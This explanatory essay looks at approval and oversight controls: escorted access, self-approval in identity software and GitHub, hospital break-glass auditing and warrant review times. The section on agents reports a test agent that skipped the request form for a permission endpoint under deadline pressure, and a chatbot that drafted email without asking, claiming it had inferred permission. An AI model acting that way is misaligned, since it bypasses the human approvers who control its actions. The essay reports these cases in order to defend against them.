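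These answers are partly convincing. An engineer without a login can't explore the system unsupervised, and may hesitate to send an obviously destructive command knowing that a person will see it. Training could also teach escorts to recognise a short list of dangerous commands. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its statement how an escort would recognise a harmful command written to look routine, which is what a spy would send. Lockbox adds a second review of the request, and its value would likewise depend on whether the reviewer saw and understood the actual commands.

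### What the government did

Within days of ProPublica's report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would look into the practice, and wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access its systems. Hours later, Microsoft announced that China-based engineering teams would no longer provide technical assistance for Defense Department cloud services. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had used its Chinese workforce to serve other parts of the US government.

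In August 2025 the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about what it called a breach of trust and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 29 August 2025). ProPublica's reporting had shown that the safeguard was weak, but not that anyone had exploited it.

Microsoft said repeatedly that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had given the Defense Department, and it didn't mention China-based operations or foreign engineers. Officials who read that plan were also approvers, and they lacked the most important fact. ProPublica now says its investigation changed government policy.

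The change Microsoft announced in July removed only engineers based in China, who worried the government most. It didn't affect the company's large operations in India and Europe, or make escorts any better at reading commands. Hegseth's rule, if enforced, would keep out every foreign engineer, so escorts would have none to supervise.

### Too little time or too little skill

More time can help an overloaded approver, because they would recognise a bad request if they looked at it properly, but it doesn't help someone who couldn't see what was wrong however long they looked.

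In the simplified model of suspicion used earlier for rare threats, *d* is how far apart good and bad requests look to the approver. If the approver can't tell them apart, *d* is zero, and the catch rate equals the share of good requests that the approver refuses. An escort in this position who refuses 5% of commands will stop 5% of the malicious ones. To stop 90%, the escort would have to refuse 90% of the legitimate work. Smaller queues, longer breaks and sterner reminders don't change this, because they affect how carefully the escort looks but don't help the escort recognise a malicious command.

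Few real approvers are completely unable to judge, and most managers in an access review have a mixture of problems. A manager may know that a colleague has moved to another team but not have reached that line of the list. On the next line, the manager may have plenty of time but no idea what the permission allows. Extra time helps with the second line only if the manager can use it to ask someone. One consultant told Baumer and colleagues about setting up chat groups where reviewers could ask each other questions and see how colleagues were getting on.

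An organisation could find out which problem it has by planting some bad requests and giving a few approvers unlimited time to find them. If the catch rate rises well above its usual level, the approvers need fewer requests or more time. If it barely changes, they need better information or training, or somebody else should make the decision. None of the access-review studies ran this test. The students' results come closest. Slower students did no better than faster ones, but they may have been slower because they found the task harder.

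Approvers may be able to say which problem they have. The students' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly well with their actual accuracy (about 0.6). But the students had all the facts in front of them, and a manager with a cryptic list might not know what they had missed, though the escort who spoke to ProPublica did. A review form with a third answer, "I can't tell", would at least separate the lines a manager cannot judge from the ones they have judged. Someone qualified would then need to look at the unjudged lines.

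Some of the questions needn't reach a manager. At one of the universities that Bauer and colleagues studied, the door-card system is linked to the registrar's records and automatically removes people's access to shared buildings and services when they leave. A similar link would have removed the access of the two employees who had left the telecommunications company, as long as somebody had recorded their departure.

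## Self-approval

The managers and digital escorts in the last section often knew too little, but at least they weren't approving their own requests. The rule against self-approval is a form of separation of duties, the principle that one person shouldn't control every step of a sensitive action. For access requests, it means that somebody other than the requester must make the decision, and the requester can't change it or get around it.

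A small amount of self-approval can do a lot of damage, because attackers can target the accounts that have it. Suppose two of the forty engineers in the earlier example can approve their own requests, and the other 38 need approval from a colleague who catches 80% of bad ones. If bad requests come evenly from all forty, the company catches 76% of them. But if an attacker takes over one of the two self-approving accounts, the company catches none of the bad requests made from it.

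The trading loss at Société Générale shows how much a bank can lose when one person holds access meant for two. That case involved leftover permissions rather than self-approved requests, but separation of duties would have required the bank to remove the trader's old permissions.

### Why comparing two names isn't enough

Software can enforce the rule by comparing accounts. In an Okta support thread, *block approving your own access when approvers are set to Group Owners* (2024), an employee explains that Okta's access-request product should check whether the requester and a possible approver have the same ID and, if they do, remove that person from the list of approvers.

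Requiring the requester and approver to be different people stops people from approving their own requests, but the person who files a request isn't always the person who receives the access. If an assistant requests payroll access for a department head, who then approves it, the two names differ even though the department head has approved their own access. Infor's *Self-Approval Settings* describes options in its business software that let a company forbid approval by the person who files the request, the person who will receive the access, or both. Another option approves a request automatically when the requester is also the approver. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester* describes a stricter default, under which approvers can view requests they submitted for themselves or others but can't act on them.

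### Who belongs to the approver group

Companies often name a group of approvers rather than one person, and the requester may belong to it. The Okta thread began when a customer complained that a group's owners could approve their own requests to join it, which a security audit had flagged. The Okta employee reproduced the problem and found that owners whom an administrator had listed individually could approve themselves, while those who were owners through another group could not.

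The customer doesn't say how many requests people had approved for themselves, and the audit flag shows that the control was weak but doesn't establish that anyone abused it. According to Okta's *Access Request Expected Reviewer Self-Attestation Behavior*, the product now blocks self-approval by both kinds of owner and leaves the request unassigned. It still allows self-approval when the requester is the specific user an administrator named as the approver. A company can close this gap by assigning approvals to a group, its owners or the requester's manager.

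In Microsoft's Entra, the approvers for a powerful administrative role can include groups of all types and guest accounts, according to Practical 365's *Don't Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*. Whoever manages such a group helps decide who can approve requests, and so needs as much oversight as the approvers. If an administrator names no approvers, Entra uses whoever currently holds one of its two most powerful administrative roles. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers.

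### Who can change the rules

A requester who can edit the approval policy doesn't need an approver. On GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, a developer proposes changes in a "pull request", and a project can require other people to approve it before the changes join the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that these rules don't apply to the project's administrators by default. A setting called "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies them to administrators too.

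That setting doesn't fully prevent self-approval. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, people with administrator access to a project can create, edit and delete its rules. An administrator could therefore weaken the approval rule and then comply with the weaker version. To guard against this, a company can keep the number of administrators small and have somebody outside the project review every rule change.

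Entra has a similar weak point, because a Privileged Role Administrator can change the approval requirements for other roles. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* therefore recommends requiring approval to activate that role. This helps only if nobody holds the role permanently, because Entra requires approval only when a person activates a role. Microsoft also warns that other administrators can change or remove the sign-in conditions for activating roles, such as which device a person must use, and advises companies to protect those administrators' accounts accordingly.

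Some products cannot fully prevent self-approval. Micro Focus' *21.2 Configuring Access Request* describes a setting that controls whether requesters can approve their own potential separation-of-duties violations, but the product's top administrators can do so whatever the setting.

### Second accounts and automated approvers

Administrators often have one account for email and another for privileged work. A check that compares only account IDs would treat the two accounts as belonging to different people. To prevent this, a company has to link every account to its owner and make the software compare owners.

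A requester may also control a program's account and could use it to approve their own request. Microsoft bars service principals, the identities that programs use in Entra, from approving role requests. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but for a time an author could have an automated workflow supply the required approval. GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but left automated approvals on by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break. GitHub says that workflows in new organisations now can't approve pull requests unless an administrator allows it. Older organisations may still have the permissive setting.

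Automated tests can also allow self-approval. Projects often require code to pass tests before it joins the main version, but on GitHub anyone who can edit the project can also set a test's result. An administrator can close this gap by naming the one app whose results count.

The distinction between tool and approver has recently become less clear. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, can count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement doesn't make clear whether Copilot's approval also counts on code that Copilot wrote. If it does, a project that requires one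 approval could accept a change that no person had approved. Although the developer doesn't control Copilot's verdict, a second run of the same AI system might miss the same problems as the first.

### Changes after approval

A requester can get approval and then change what it covers. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that a developer could add different code after the review, or that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the change is merged.

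GitHub has a setting, which administrators have to switch on, that can prevent this by recording exactly which changes a reviewer approved and cancelling the approval if they later differ. It cancels Copilot's approvals just as it does human reviewers'. But even a corrected typo then sends the pull request back to the approvers, which adds to the repetition that wears them out. For pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub offers a compromise that lets earlier approvals stand as long as somebody other than the person who made the latest change approves it. Most of the reviewers may then never see the final version, so GitHub still recommends cancelling old approvals if a project is worried about people adding unapproved code.

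Refusals also need protection, because GitHub lets anyone with permission to edit the project, possibly including the author, dismiss a request for changes if the reviewer who made it is unavailable. Administrators can restrict who may do this, and GitHub added that restriction to its newer system of rules in July (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

Approved access can also continue when the conditions attached to it are no longer met. A company may require people to activate an Entra role from a company-managed laptop, but once the role is active, they can sign in and use it from another device. Microsoft suggests adding a second policy that enforces the device requirement while the role is in use.

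### When no approver answers

If the only possible approver is the requester, or everyone else is on holiday, Entra lets the request lapse after 24 hours, and Okta leaves it unassigned. Both approaches prevent self-approval, but they also stop work, which gives people a reason to look for a way around the process.

Other products pass the request to someone else. If the requester is the only member of the approver group, the request goes to the requester's manager, or to an administrator if there isn't one, according to documentation quoted in SailPoint's *Governance group approval*. SailPoint also lets companies set up a chain of further approvers, ending with a fallback approver who gets the request if nobody else has acted, according to its *Managing Requests for Roles and Access Profiles*. By default, SailPoint denies a request that approvers haven't fully approved after 90 days.

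A fallback approver closes the gap only if they're independent and know enough to judge the request. An administrator who receives every unanswered request in a company may understand little more about them than the department head did about "FIN_AP_RW_02". Okta's *Allow requesters to escalate tasks* describes an option for requesters to send a stalled request to the original approver's manager. A company that turns this on should check what happens when that manager is the requester.

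Automatic approval is the riskiest way to avoid a delay. SailPoint prevents self-approval by default, but a company can set it to approve a step automatically when the requester is also that step's approver. Any other approval steps still apply. If there aren't any, nobody independent reviews the request, so a company that uses this option needs a second step with a different approver.

Strict rules can also lock everyone out. Suppose an Entra customer requires approval to activate its top administrative roles, names no approvers, and lets nobody hold those roles permanently. The default approvers are administrators whose roles are active, but nobody can activate a role without an approver. Microsoft recommends naming specific approvers and keeping emergency access accounts.

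### Agents that supply their owner's approval

An AI agent that works through its owner's account makes self-approval possible without a second account. The software treats the agent and its owner as the same user, so the agent may be able to approve anything the owner can. If the owner also approves colleagues' requests, the agent could answer those too, and the log would show the owner's name. Entra's ban on service principals wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be using a person's account.

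In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a test in which an agent that was supposed to file access requests tried to skip the approver. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the agent skipped the request form and tried the permission endpoint, through which software changes people's access.

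This is an anecdote from one industry author, Vuppala, who doesn't name the agent or say how often this happened or whether the attempt succeeded. But the failure is plausible, since the agent had a goal, a deadline and a more direct route than the form.

Michael and Roesner saw a commercial agent treat its user's instructions as approval. When they asked the Claude chatbot why it had created an email draft without asking, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An AI model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, and the researchers couldn't inspect the software, but they found a record in the browser that marked the action as not needing approval. These users had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee an approval request, unlike someone who writes an allow-rule, who chooses to give permission in advance.

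Vuppala's remedy is to give the agent its own identity and a single narrow job. The system records the agent, the employee, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a request to view the dashboard. The agent's connection can check who has access but can't change it. A separate service makes the change after the designated approver agrees, and takes the details from the approved record, not from the agent. If the agent calls the permission endpoint, the application rejects the call. He recommends testing this before launch by giving the agent the same user and urgent deadline, and checking that the employee's permissions haven't changed.

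An agent with its own identity can file a request under one name, and its owner can approve it under another. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval doesn't count on a pull request that Copilot wrote for them, so another reviewer has to approve it. GitHub can apply this rule because it runs Copilot and knows who assigned the task. It may not know who owns a bot that it doesn't run, in which case the company using the bot would have to record the owner itself.

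### What a fingerprint or security key proves

An agent's owner still has to confirm some actions, but the confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the button itself. For riskier requests, Vuppala suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that tests for a live person. A physical security key that someone has to touch works similarly. Software that controls the owner's browser can open the request and press "approve", but the approval doesn't go through until a person touches the key or scans a finger.

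An identity check proves that someone was present when a role was activated only if the check is recent. According to Microsoft, Entra may not require a second proof of identity at activation if the user gave one earlier in the session. Administrators can require a new check for each activation, but a user who passes one can activate other roles for the next 10 minutes without another check.

Even a new check proves only that somebody who could unlock the device was present and acted, not that they read the request, understood it or would have agreed if they had. A fingerprint reader would not have helped a Microsoft escort spot a malicious command, and callers have already persuaded people to approve passkeys that the callers had requested. Vuppala wants the record to state what the person saw and to authorise only that, which would stop an agent from switching the request afterwards but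 wouldn't make an obscure permission name any clearer.

People can also become habituated to touching a key, as they do to clicking a button. The extra second or two probably won't make them more careful, since forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets in the search experiments. SailPoint lets companies require approvers to sign in again only for sensitive or regulated access, which at least keeps the extra step uncommon.

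## Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals deliberately let staff approve their own access to patient records in emergencies. A doctor treating an unconscious new patient at night may need to know which drugs the patient takes, and the patient could die if the doctor had to wait for a colleague's approval. Many record systems therefore offer emergency access, also called "break-glass" access after the glass that covers a fire alarm. The doctor declares a need, usually by choosing or typing a reason, and the record opens at once.

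Better rules would reduce the need for emergency access but couldn't remove it. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), describes care as often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict access rules. Even keeping track of who works where is difficult. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre note that junior doctors and medical students may change departments as often as once a week.

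Hospital staff get immediate access to records and accept that somebody may check later whether they needed it. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes it as common practice to let some staff open almost any record, subject to a strict audit afterward. Even when the audit catches improper access, the employee has already read the patient's record. This arrangement also requires exceptions to be rare enough for someone to review them.

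### Exceptions as everyday work

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that made extensive use of access exceptions. They concluded that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives approximate figures for a Norwegian study that appears to be this one. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of the system's users had done so.

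Staff overrode the rules to do their jobs because the rules didn't fit the work, so these figures don't mean that half of the patients had been spied on. Many of the reasons staff entered were uninformative, but Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative ones were a starting point for working out how to meet the same needs without exceptions.

Magnussen and Stavik, in a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also found staff using emergency access extensively in everyday work. They explain that hospitals typically gave access to everyone on the patient's ward or unit, but people elsewhere in the hospital also take part in treatment. Under such a rule, a specialist on another floor has to use emergency access when the ward asks for advice.

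Later researchers have rarely counted the same thing, so it is harder to tell whether the pattern has persisted. A 2020 systematic review by Rule and colleagues found that many studies of hospital access logs lacked standardised measures and information about the context of each access, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026).

The most detailed later evidence from Norway comes from Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office. For its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, auditors tested the record systems of four large hospital trusts in spring 2014. The trusts had two kinds of exception, and both required a reason. "Actualised" access opened the records of patients who were not yet admitted, were in another department or had gone home. A broader emergency right, which only two trusts used, covered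 all patients, including those in psychiatric and addiction care.

Staff use actualised access for a lot of ordinary work, such as reading a patient's history the day before an operation or answering a question from the patient's family doctor after discharge. How often this work requires an exception depends on when the hospital allows normal access. Staff in Oslo generally kept normal access for 14 days after a patient left, while staff in Bergen kept it for 60. Opening the record to answer a family doctor's question on day 20 would need a declared exception in Oslo but not in Bergen.

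An exception could also let in more people than the one who asked for it. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee actualised a record, other staff could open it for 24 hours without giving a reason, even across the boundary between psychiatric and other care. Some employees at other trusts didn't know they had the right to make exceptions.

Riksrevisjonen tested the controls but did not count how often staff used exceptions, so the audit can't show whether exceptions had become more or less common since 2006. It does show that large hospitals still relied on them for predictable tasks eight years later.

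A hospital can reduce the number of exceptions by widening normal access, but then, as with a coding agent's allow-rule, nobody has to give a reason for anything it covers. In one psychiatric department in Oslo, an employee who couldn't use exceptions had normal access to former patients' records with no time limit. Guidance from Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, requires care providers to analyse needs and risks before they assign access, even if they also check the logs afterwards.

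### Why nobody checks afterwards

The number of reviewers a hospital needs is

exceptions per day × minutes per check ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

If staff used exceptions to open half of 100,000 records, there were at least 50,000 exceptions to check. If a group of hospitals produced that many in a month with 20 working days, reviewers would have to check 2,500 a day. At five minutes per check, that is 12,500 minutes of work a day, enough to occupy about 26 full-time reviewers working eight hours each. Five minutes is optimistic if the reviewer has to find out what the patient was being treated for and then telephone the employee.

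One or two reviewers could check a 5% sample of those exceptions, but an employee who snooped once would have a 95% chance of going unchecked. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the workload at a large hospital and concluded that a complete audit was not feasible and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job.

The Norwegian trusts did far less than that. Oslo University Hospital reported more than 100 million patient record lookups a year, most of which may have been under normal access. It reviewed the logs of well-known patients twice a year, along with those of patients who had complained. The University Hospital of North Norway checked its logs 45 times in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did so about ten times a year. Bergen reviewed its use of the broader emergency right every month, which is easier when a hospital mostly reserves that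 right for doctors.

Even with more reviewers, the logs would have been hard to audit because they often didn't contain a usable reason. Rostad and Edsberg wrote that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because of its size and its predefined, uninformative reasons. In 2014 staff told the Norwegian auditors that the predefined reasons didn't match their work. Like the insurance company's access-review software, which accepted question marks, all four trusts' systems accepted any word or character in place of a real reason, which leaves a reviewer to investigate from scratch.

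The log might not always identify the right employee. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control, requires login checks strong enough for the records to show who actually had access. At two of the four trusts, staff admitted borrowing each other's usernames and passwords.

The people who could have judged the log entries rarely saw them. St. Olavs believed that only heads of department and similar managers could realistically compare a log with what employees needed for work. But most of the departments the auditors visited didn't know how to obtain the logs, which they had to order from central staff. Bauer and colleagues found the same split between those who could judge the entries and those who had the logs at universities and non-profit organisations.

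All four trusts acknowledged that their methods were unsuited to finding snooping. Riksrevisjonen concluded that discovering any would be almost a matter of chance. The cases St. Olavs uncovered came from specific suspicions and tips from patients.

### Letting a program explain the ordinary accesses

If most accesses have an innocent explanation, a program may be able to find it and leave people to review only the accesses it can't explain. Fabbri and LeFevre call this explanation-based auditing. They noticed that a hospital's database often contains the reason for an access. For example, an appointment between Alice and Dr Dave would explain why he opened her record.

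The program takes a log entry, which names an employee and a patient, and looks for a chain of records that connects them. The shortest chain is a single appointment between the two. If Dr Dave opened the record of a patient named Bob, a longer chain might show that Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in Dr Dave's department. An appointment with someone unconnected to Dr Dave wouldn't count, because it doesn't explain why Dr Dave in particular opened the record. When the program finds a chain, it describes the connection in a plain sentence for patients or auditors. People then need to examine only the entries without a chain.

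An algorithm searches the database for kinds of chain that account for many accesses, and an administrator reviews its suggestions and decides which are acceptable before the hospital uses them.

Hospitals often don't record who works with whom, so the program infers this from the log. Each time two employees have opened the same patient's record, the program adds 1/*n*² to the strength of their link, where *n* is the number of employees who opened that record. A record opened only by a nurse and a doctor adds a quarter to their link, while one opened by 100 people adds one ten-thousandth to the link between any two of them. The program then sorts employees into groups with strong links. One group it found was cancer centre staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students on placement with them that week.

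Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week-long access log from the University of Michigan Health System, covering 4.5 million accesses by about 12,000 users. Using the inferred groups, they could explain over 94% of accesses on the last day.

Repeat accesses inflated that percentage, because they made up most of the total and the program treated an earlier access by the same employee as an explanation. An employee's first access to a patient's record was much harder to explain. Appointments, visits and documents that named the employee explained only about 11% of first accesses. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records and the inferred groups, the program explained about 73% of first accesses on the last day.

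The unexplained accesses weren't necessarily suspicious. Anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital were among the departments with the most, and their legitimate work left little trace in the data. The data also covered only a few weeks, so a hospital with complete records should be able to explain more of the accesses.

At five minutes each, checking all 4.5 million accesses in a week would take about 9,400 full-time reviewers, more than three-quarters of the number of people using the system. If the program cleared 94% of the accesses, the hospital would still need about 560 reviewers to check the remaining 270,000.

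Hospitals therefore need a way to choose among the unexplained accesses. Many use rules that flag risky situations, such as employees opening the records of relatives or co-workers. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) observe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that such rules seem logical but that researchers had done little to test them. Menon and colleagues instead trained a program on past accesses to flag any access that looked unusual compared with those of similar users. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection*, their method relied on data from a single site and ignored details such as the time of day.

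### What an explanation can hide

A program that explains more accesses may also explain more improper ones. Fabbri and LeFevre tested for this by adding invented accesses that each paired a random employee with a random patient. When the program used one broad set of inferred groups and only data on appointments, visits and documents, it explained about one invented first access for every 13 real ones. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology data, it explained about one for every two real ones.

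Real snoopers would probably be harder to catch than these random pairs, because they don't choose patients at random. In 2008, for example, hospital employees improperly opened the singer Britney Spears's record. Another employee might, out of curiosity, open the record of a colleague who is a patient on their own ward, and the program could explain that access by the employee's work with the patient's doctor.

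The program also can't determine why someone who does treat the patient opened a particular page. Suppose a nurse treating a man's broken wrist reads his old psychiatric notes out of curiosity. The program clears the access because his appointment explains why she opened his record. To catch her, the hospital would need rules about which parts of a record each kind of treatment requires, so it would again have to predict what staff need.

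Patients may notice things that neither the program nor an auditor can. A woman who sees her former husband's name in her log knows that something is wrong, even if he works in the right department. By 2014, Norwegian patients had a legal right to a printout of their log. But patients often won't recognise the name of a radiologist who properly looked at their X-ray, which is partly why the Michigan researchers wanted to show them explanations of the accesses. Patients could then report any access that still looked suspicious.

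### Whether the threat of review deters staff

Hospitals can deter improper access without catching every case if staff expect that they might be caught. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey at a large Taiwanese medical centre in which both the certainty and the severity of punishment predicted whether employees intended to follow the privacy rules. The survey had 303 responses and measured only intentions, which staff may not act on.

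Severe punishment may not deter many people if they think detection is unlikely. The University Hospital of North Norway dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings over breaches it recorded between 2011 and 2013. But with about 15 log checks a year, an employee could reasonably expect not to be caught.

A trial at a large US academic medical centre measured what staff did after being told that their unauthorised access had been detected. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom the monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission in the first seven months of 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night they were flagged, saying that the system had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised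 access violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no warning.

Four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of those who received no warning (40%). Those 90 employees committed another 326 violations in total. The centre took no disciplinary action until the trial had ended, so the difference came from the email and any consequences employees thought might follow it.

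The trial is strong evidence that a prompt warning stops people from repeating an offence. It can't show whether the prospect of a warning prevents a first offence, because everyone in the trial had already offended. It also covered unauthorised access in general, rather than cases where staff had declared an emergency. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but describes the choice of recipients as random, so the groups may not have been comparable. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals.

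The emails also depended on a system that could identify an improper access on the day it happened. A hospital that checks ten logs a year will find almost no violations to warn employees about. Explanation-based auditing could help by narrowing the search, but the rule used in Michigan treats repeat access as innocent. Of the trial's 326 repeat violations by employees who received no warning, 313 involved the same patient as before. The Michigan rule would have cleared all 313 because the employee had already opened the record. A hospital could avoid this by accepting a repeat access only if the first access had its own explanation.

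## Search warrants and FBI database queries

Police in the United States generally have to ask a judge for a warrant before they search a home, unlike hospital staff, who can open a record first and justify it later. The officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, roughly a fair chance that the search will find evidence of a crime.

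Judges have some advantages over colleagues who approve access requests at work. They are independent of the police, and most have a law degree. But they hear only one side, because the person whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the application and can't object.

### How Utah's judges review warrants

The largest study of this process, *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), analysed 33,465 applications that police officers in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them.

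An officer chooses a template, fills in the facts, lists what the police want to search or seize, and submits the application. The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and either approves it or refuses and gives a reason. Software records, to the second, when the judge opened the application and when they decided. The researchers treated the time between the two as the review time. This is an upper limit on how long the judge spent reading, because it also includes any interruptions and time spent correcting and issuing the warrant.

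Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and 11% took no more than a minute. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved about 93% on first submission and 98% after officers revised and resubmitted some of those refused. A high approval rate may only mean that most requests were good, so the review times are more useful evidence.

Refusals took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals. A refusal could be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing requirement but has to check all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges expect to approve, and that they slow down only when something looks wrong. Some of the extra time may be spent writing the reason for the refusal. Either way, a judge with other work waiting can get to it sooner by approving.

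### What review time can show

An organisation can calculate review times from its logs without knowing which requests were bad. The approver can't have read the whole request if

review time < number of words ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

The fastest speed the researchers considered was 650 words per minute, at which a 1,000-word affidavit takes 92 seconds to read. A judge who approves one in 60 seconds has almost certainly skipped part of it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the judge read it all, because the judge may have opened the document and then done something else. Review time is also of little use for checking one-line access requests, which anyone can read in two seconds. A company would learn more about those by logging whether the approver opened the support ticket.

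The median approved affidavit in Utah had 979 words. A judge would need to read 345 words per minute to finish it in the median approval time. The average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words per minute, though judges probably read legal documents faster. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

That conclusion depends on the assumed reading speed and on how much of an affidavit a judge needs to read. About half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which a judge could read in two minutes at an ordinary pace.

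Longer affidavits should take longer to review if judges read them closely, but the researchers also found almost no correlation between length and review time (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A few applications left open for hours could hide a relationship, and the researchers removed only reviews longer than 60 hours. When they controlled for other factors, such as the type of warrant and the judge's experience, an extra 600 words added about a minute. Their medians for different types of crime also suggest that length mattered.

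| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drug (31 warrants) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The last column divides the median length by the median time, so it is only a rough guide to how fast judges read. Judges generally took longer over the types of warrant with longer affidavits, which they wouldn't do if they were approving applications without looking at them. The typical application probably got a quick reading that focused on the facts.

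The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median length of these warrants was 1,008 words, including 438 words of facts, which is not unusually short. The median review took 43 seconds, so a judge would have had to read about 610 words per minute to finish the facts alone, with no time left to think about them or issue the warrant. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock raid at night, for which the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification.

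### Innocent explanations for quick reviews

Judges and academics who saw early results suggested several harmless reasons for the speed, and the researchers tested them.

Warrants in drunk-driving cases are simple and urgent. The police usually want a blood sample, the affidavits are nearly identical, and the evidence disappears as the driver's body breaks down the alcohol. Judges approved these warrants in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but the median for all other approvals was still only 3 minutes 11 seconds.

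Judges may also have seen much of the text before. An officer might resubmit an application after fixing one fault, or file nearly identical ones for several suspects in the same crime. Excluding resubmissions raised the median approval time by only three seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it slightly, to about 2 minutes 40 seconds.

In some districts, prosecutors commonly check applications before the judge sees them. These checks may well improve the applications, but they don't explain the quick reviews. If judges were relying on prosecutors, they should have spent less time on the checked applications. Among approved warrants, the researchers found no significant difference in review time. Across all decisions, judges spent nearly two minutes longer on the checked applications, perhaps because prosecutors get involved in complicated cases.

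Workload could partly explain the speed of reviews in the busiest districts. The district that includes Salt Lake City received about 15 applications a day on average, usually with one judge on call. Reviewing them would take about 45 minutes at three minutes each, but over two and a half hours at ten minutes each, and the same judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. But Utah's eight districts each averaged only about four applications a day. Quick reviews also existed before electronic warrants. A 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite found that the median length of 84 observed warrant proceedings was 2 minutes 12 seconds.

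Officers may apply only when they are confident of approval, and this explanation for the high approval rate is the hardest to rule out. Clarke made a similar argument about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Officers have reason to be selective, since a refused application wastes their time and a court may throw out evidence from a bad warrant. The researchers accept that this selectivity may account for much of the high approval rate.

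Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If officers had learned a single standard and met it, the rates should have been closer together, unless the stricter judges happened to receive weaker applications.

Several officers also told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and often waited to apply until a more favourable judge came on duty. These officers were in effect choosing the approver. Strict judges then have less influence than their refusal rates suggest, because they see fewer of the applications they would have refused.

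### What quick approval lets through

The study can't show how many bad applications judges caught, because nobody planted any and the researchers couldn't obtain the text of refused applications to check whether judges had refused the right ones. Instead, they read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants, then 40 of those approved within a minute.

They found several warrants with weak or overly broad grounds but don't give an error rate. One warrant let police take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat. The police may have wanted to compare the DNA with traces on the gun, but they didn't say so in the affidavit.

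In another case, the officer seems to have put information in the wrong boxes on the form. After a 39-second review, the judge issued a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector", without saying whose phone it was. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the short warrant before issuing it should have noticed it.

Reading more slowly won't catch every bad application, because judges depend on what officers tell them. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. According to press reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge who reviewed the warrant signed five in 12 minutes. The researchers also write that later investigations found officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. Careful reading might have exposed a weak argument for entering without warning,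 but it can't reliably expose a plausible false statement.

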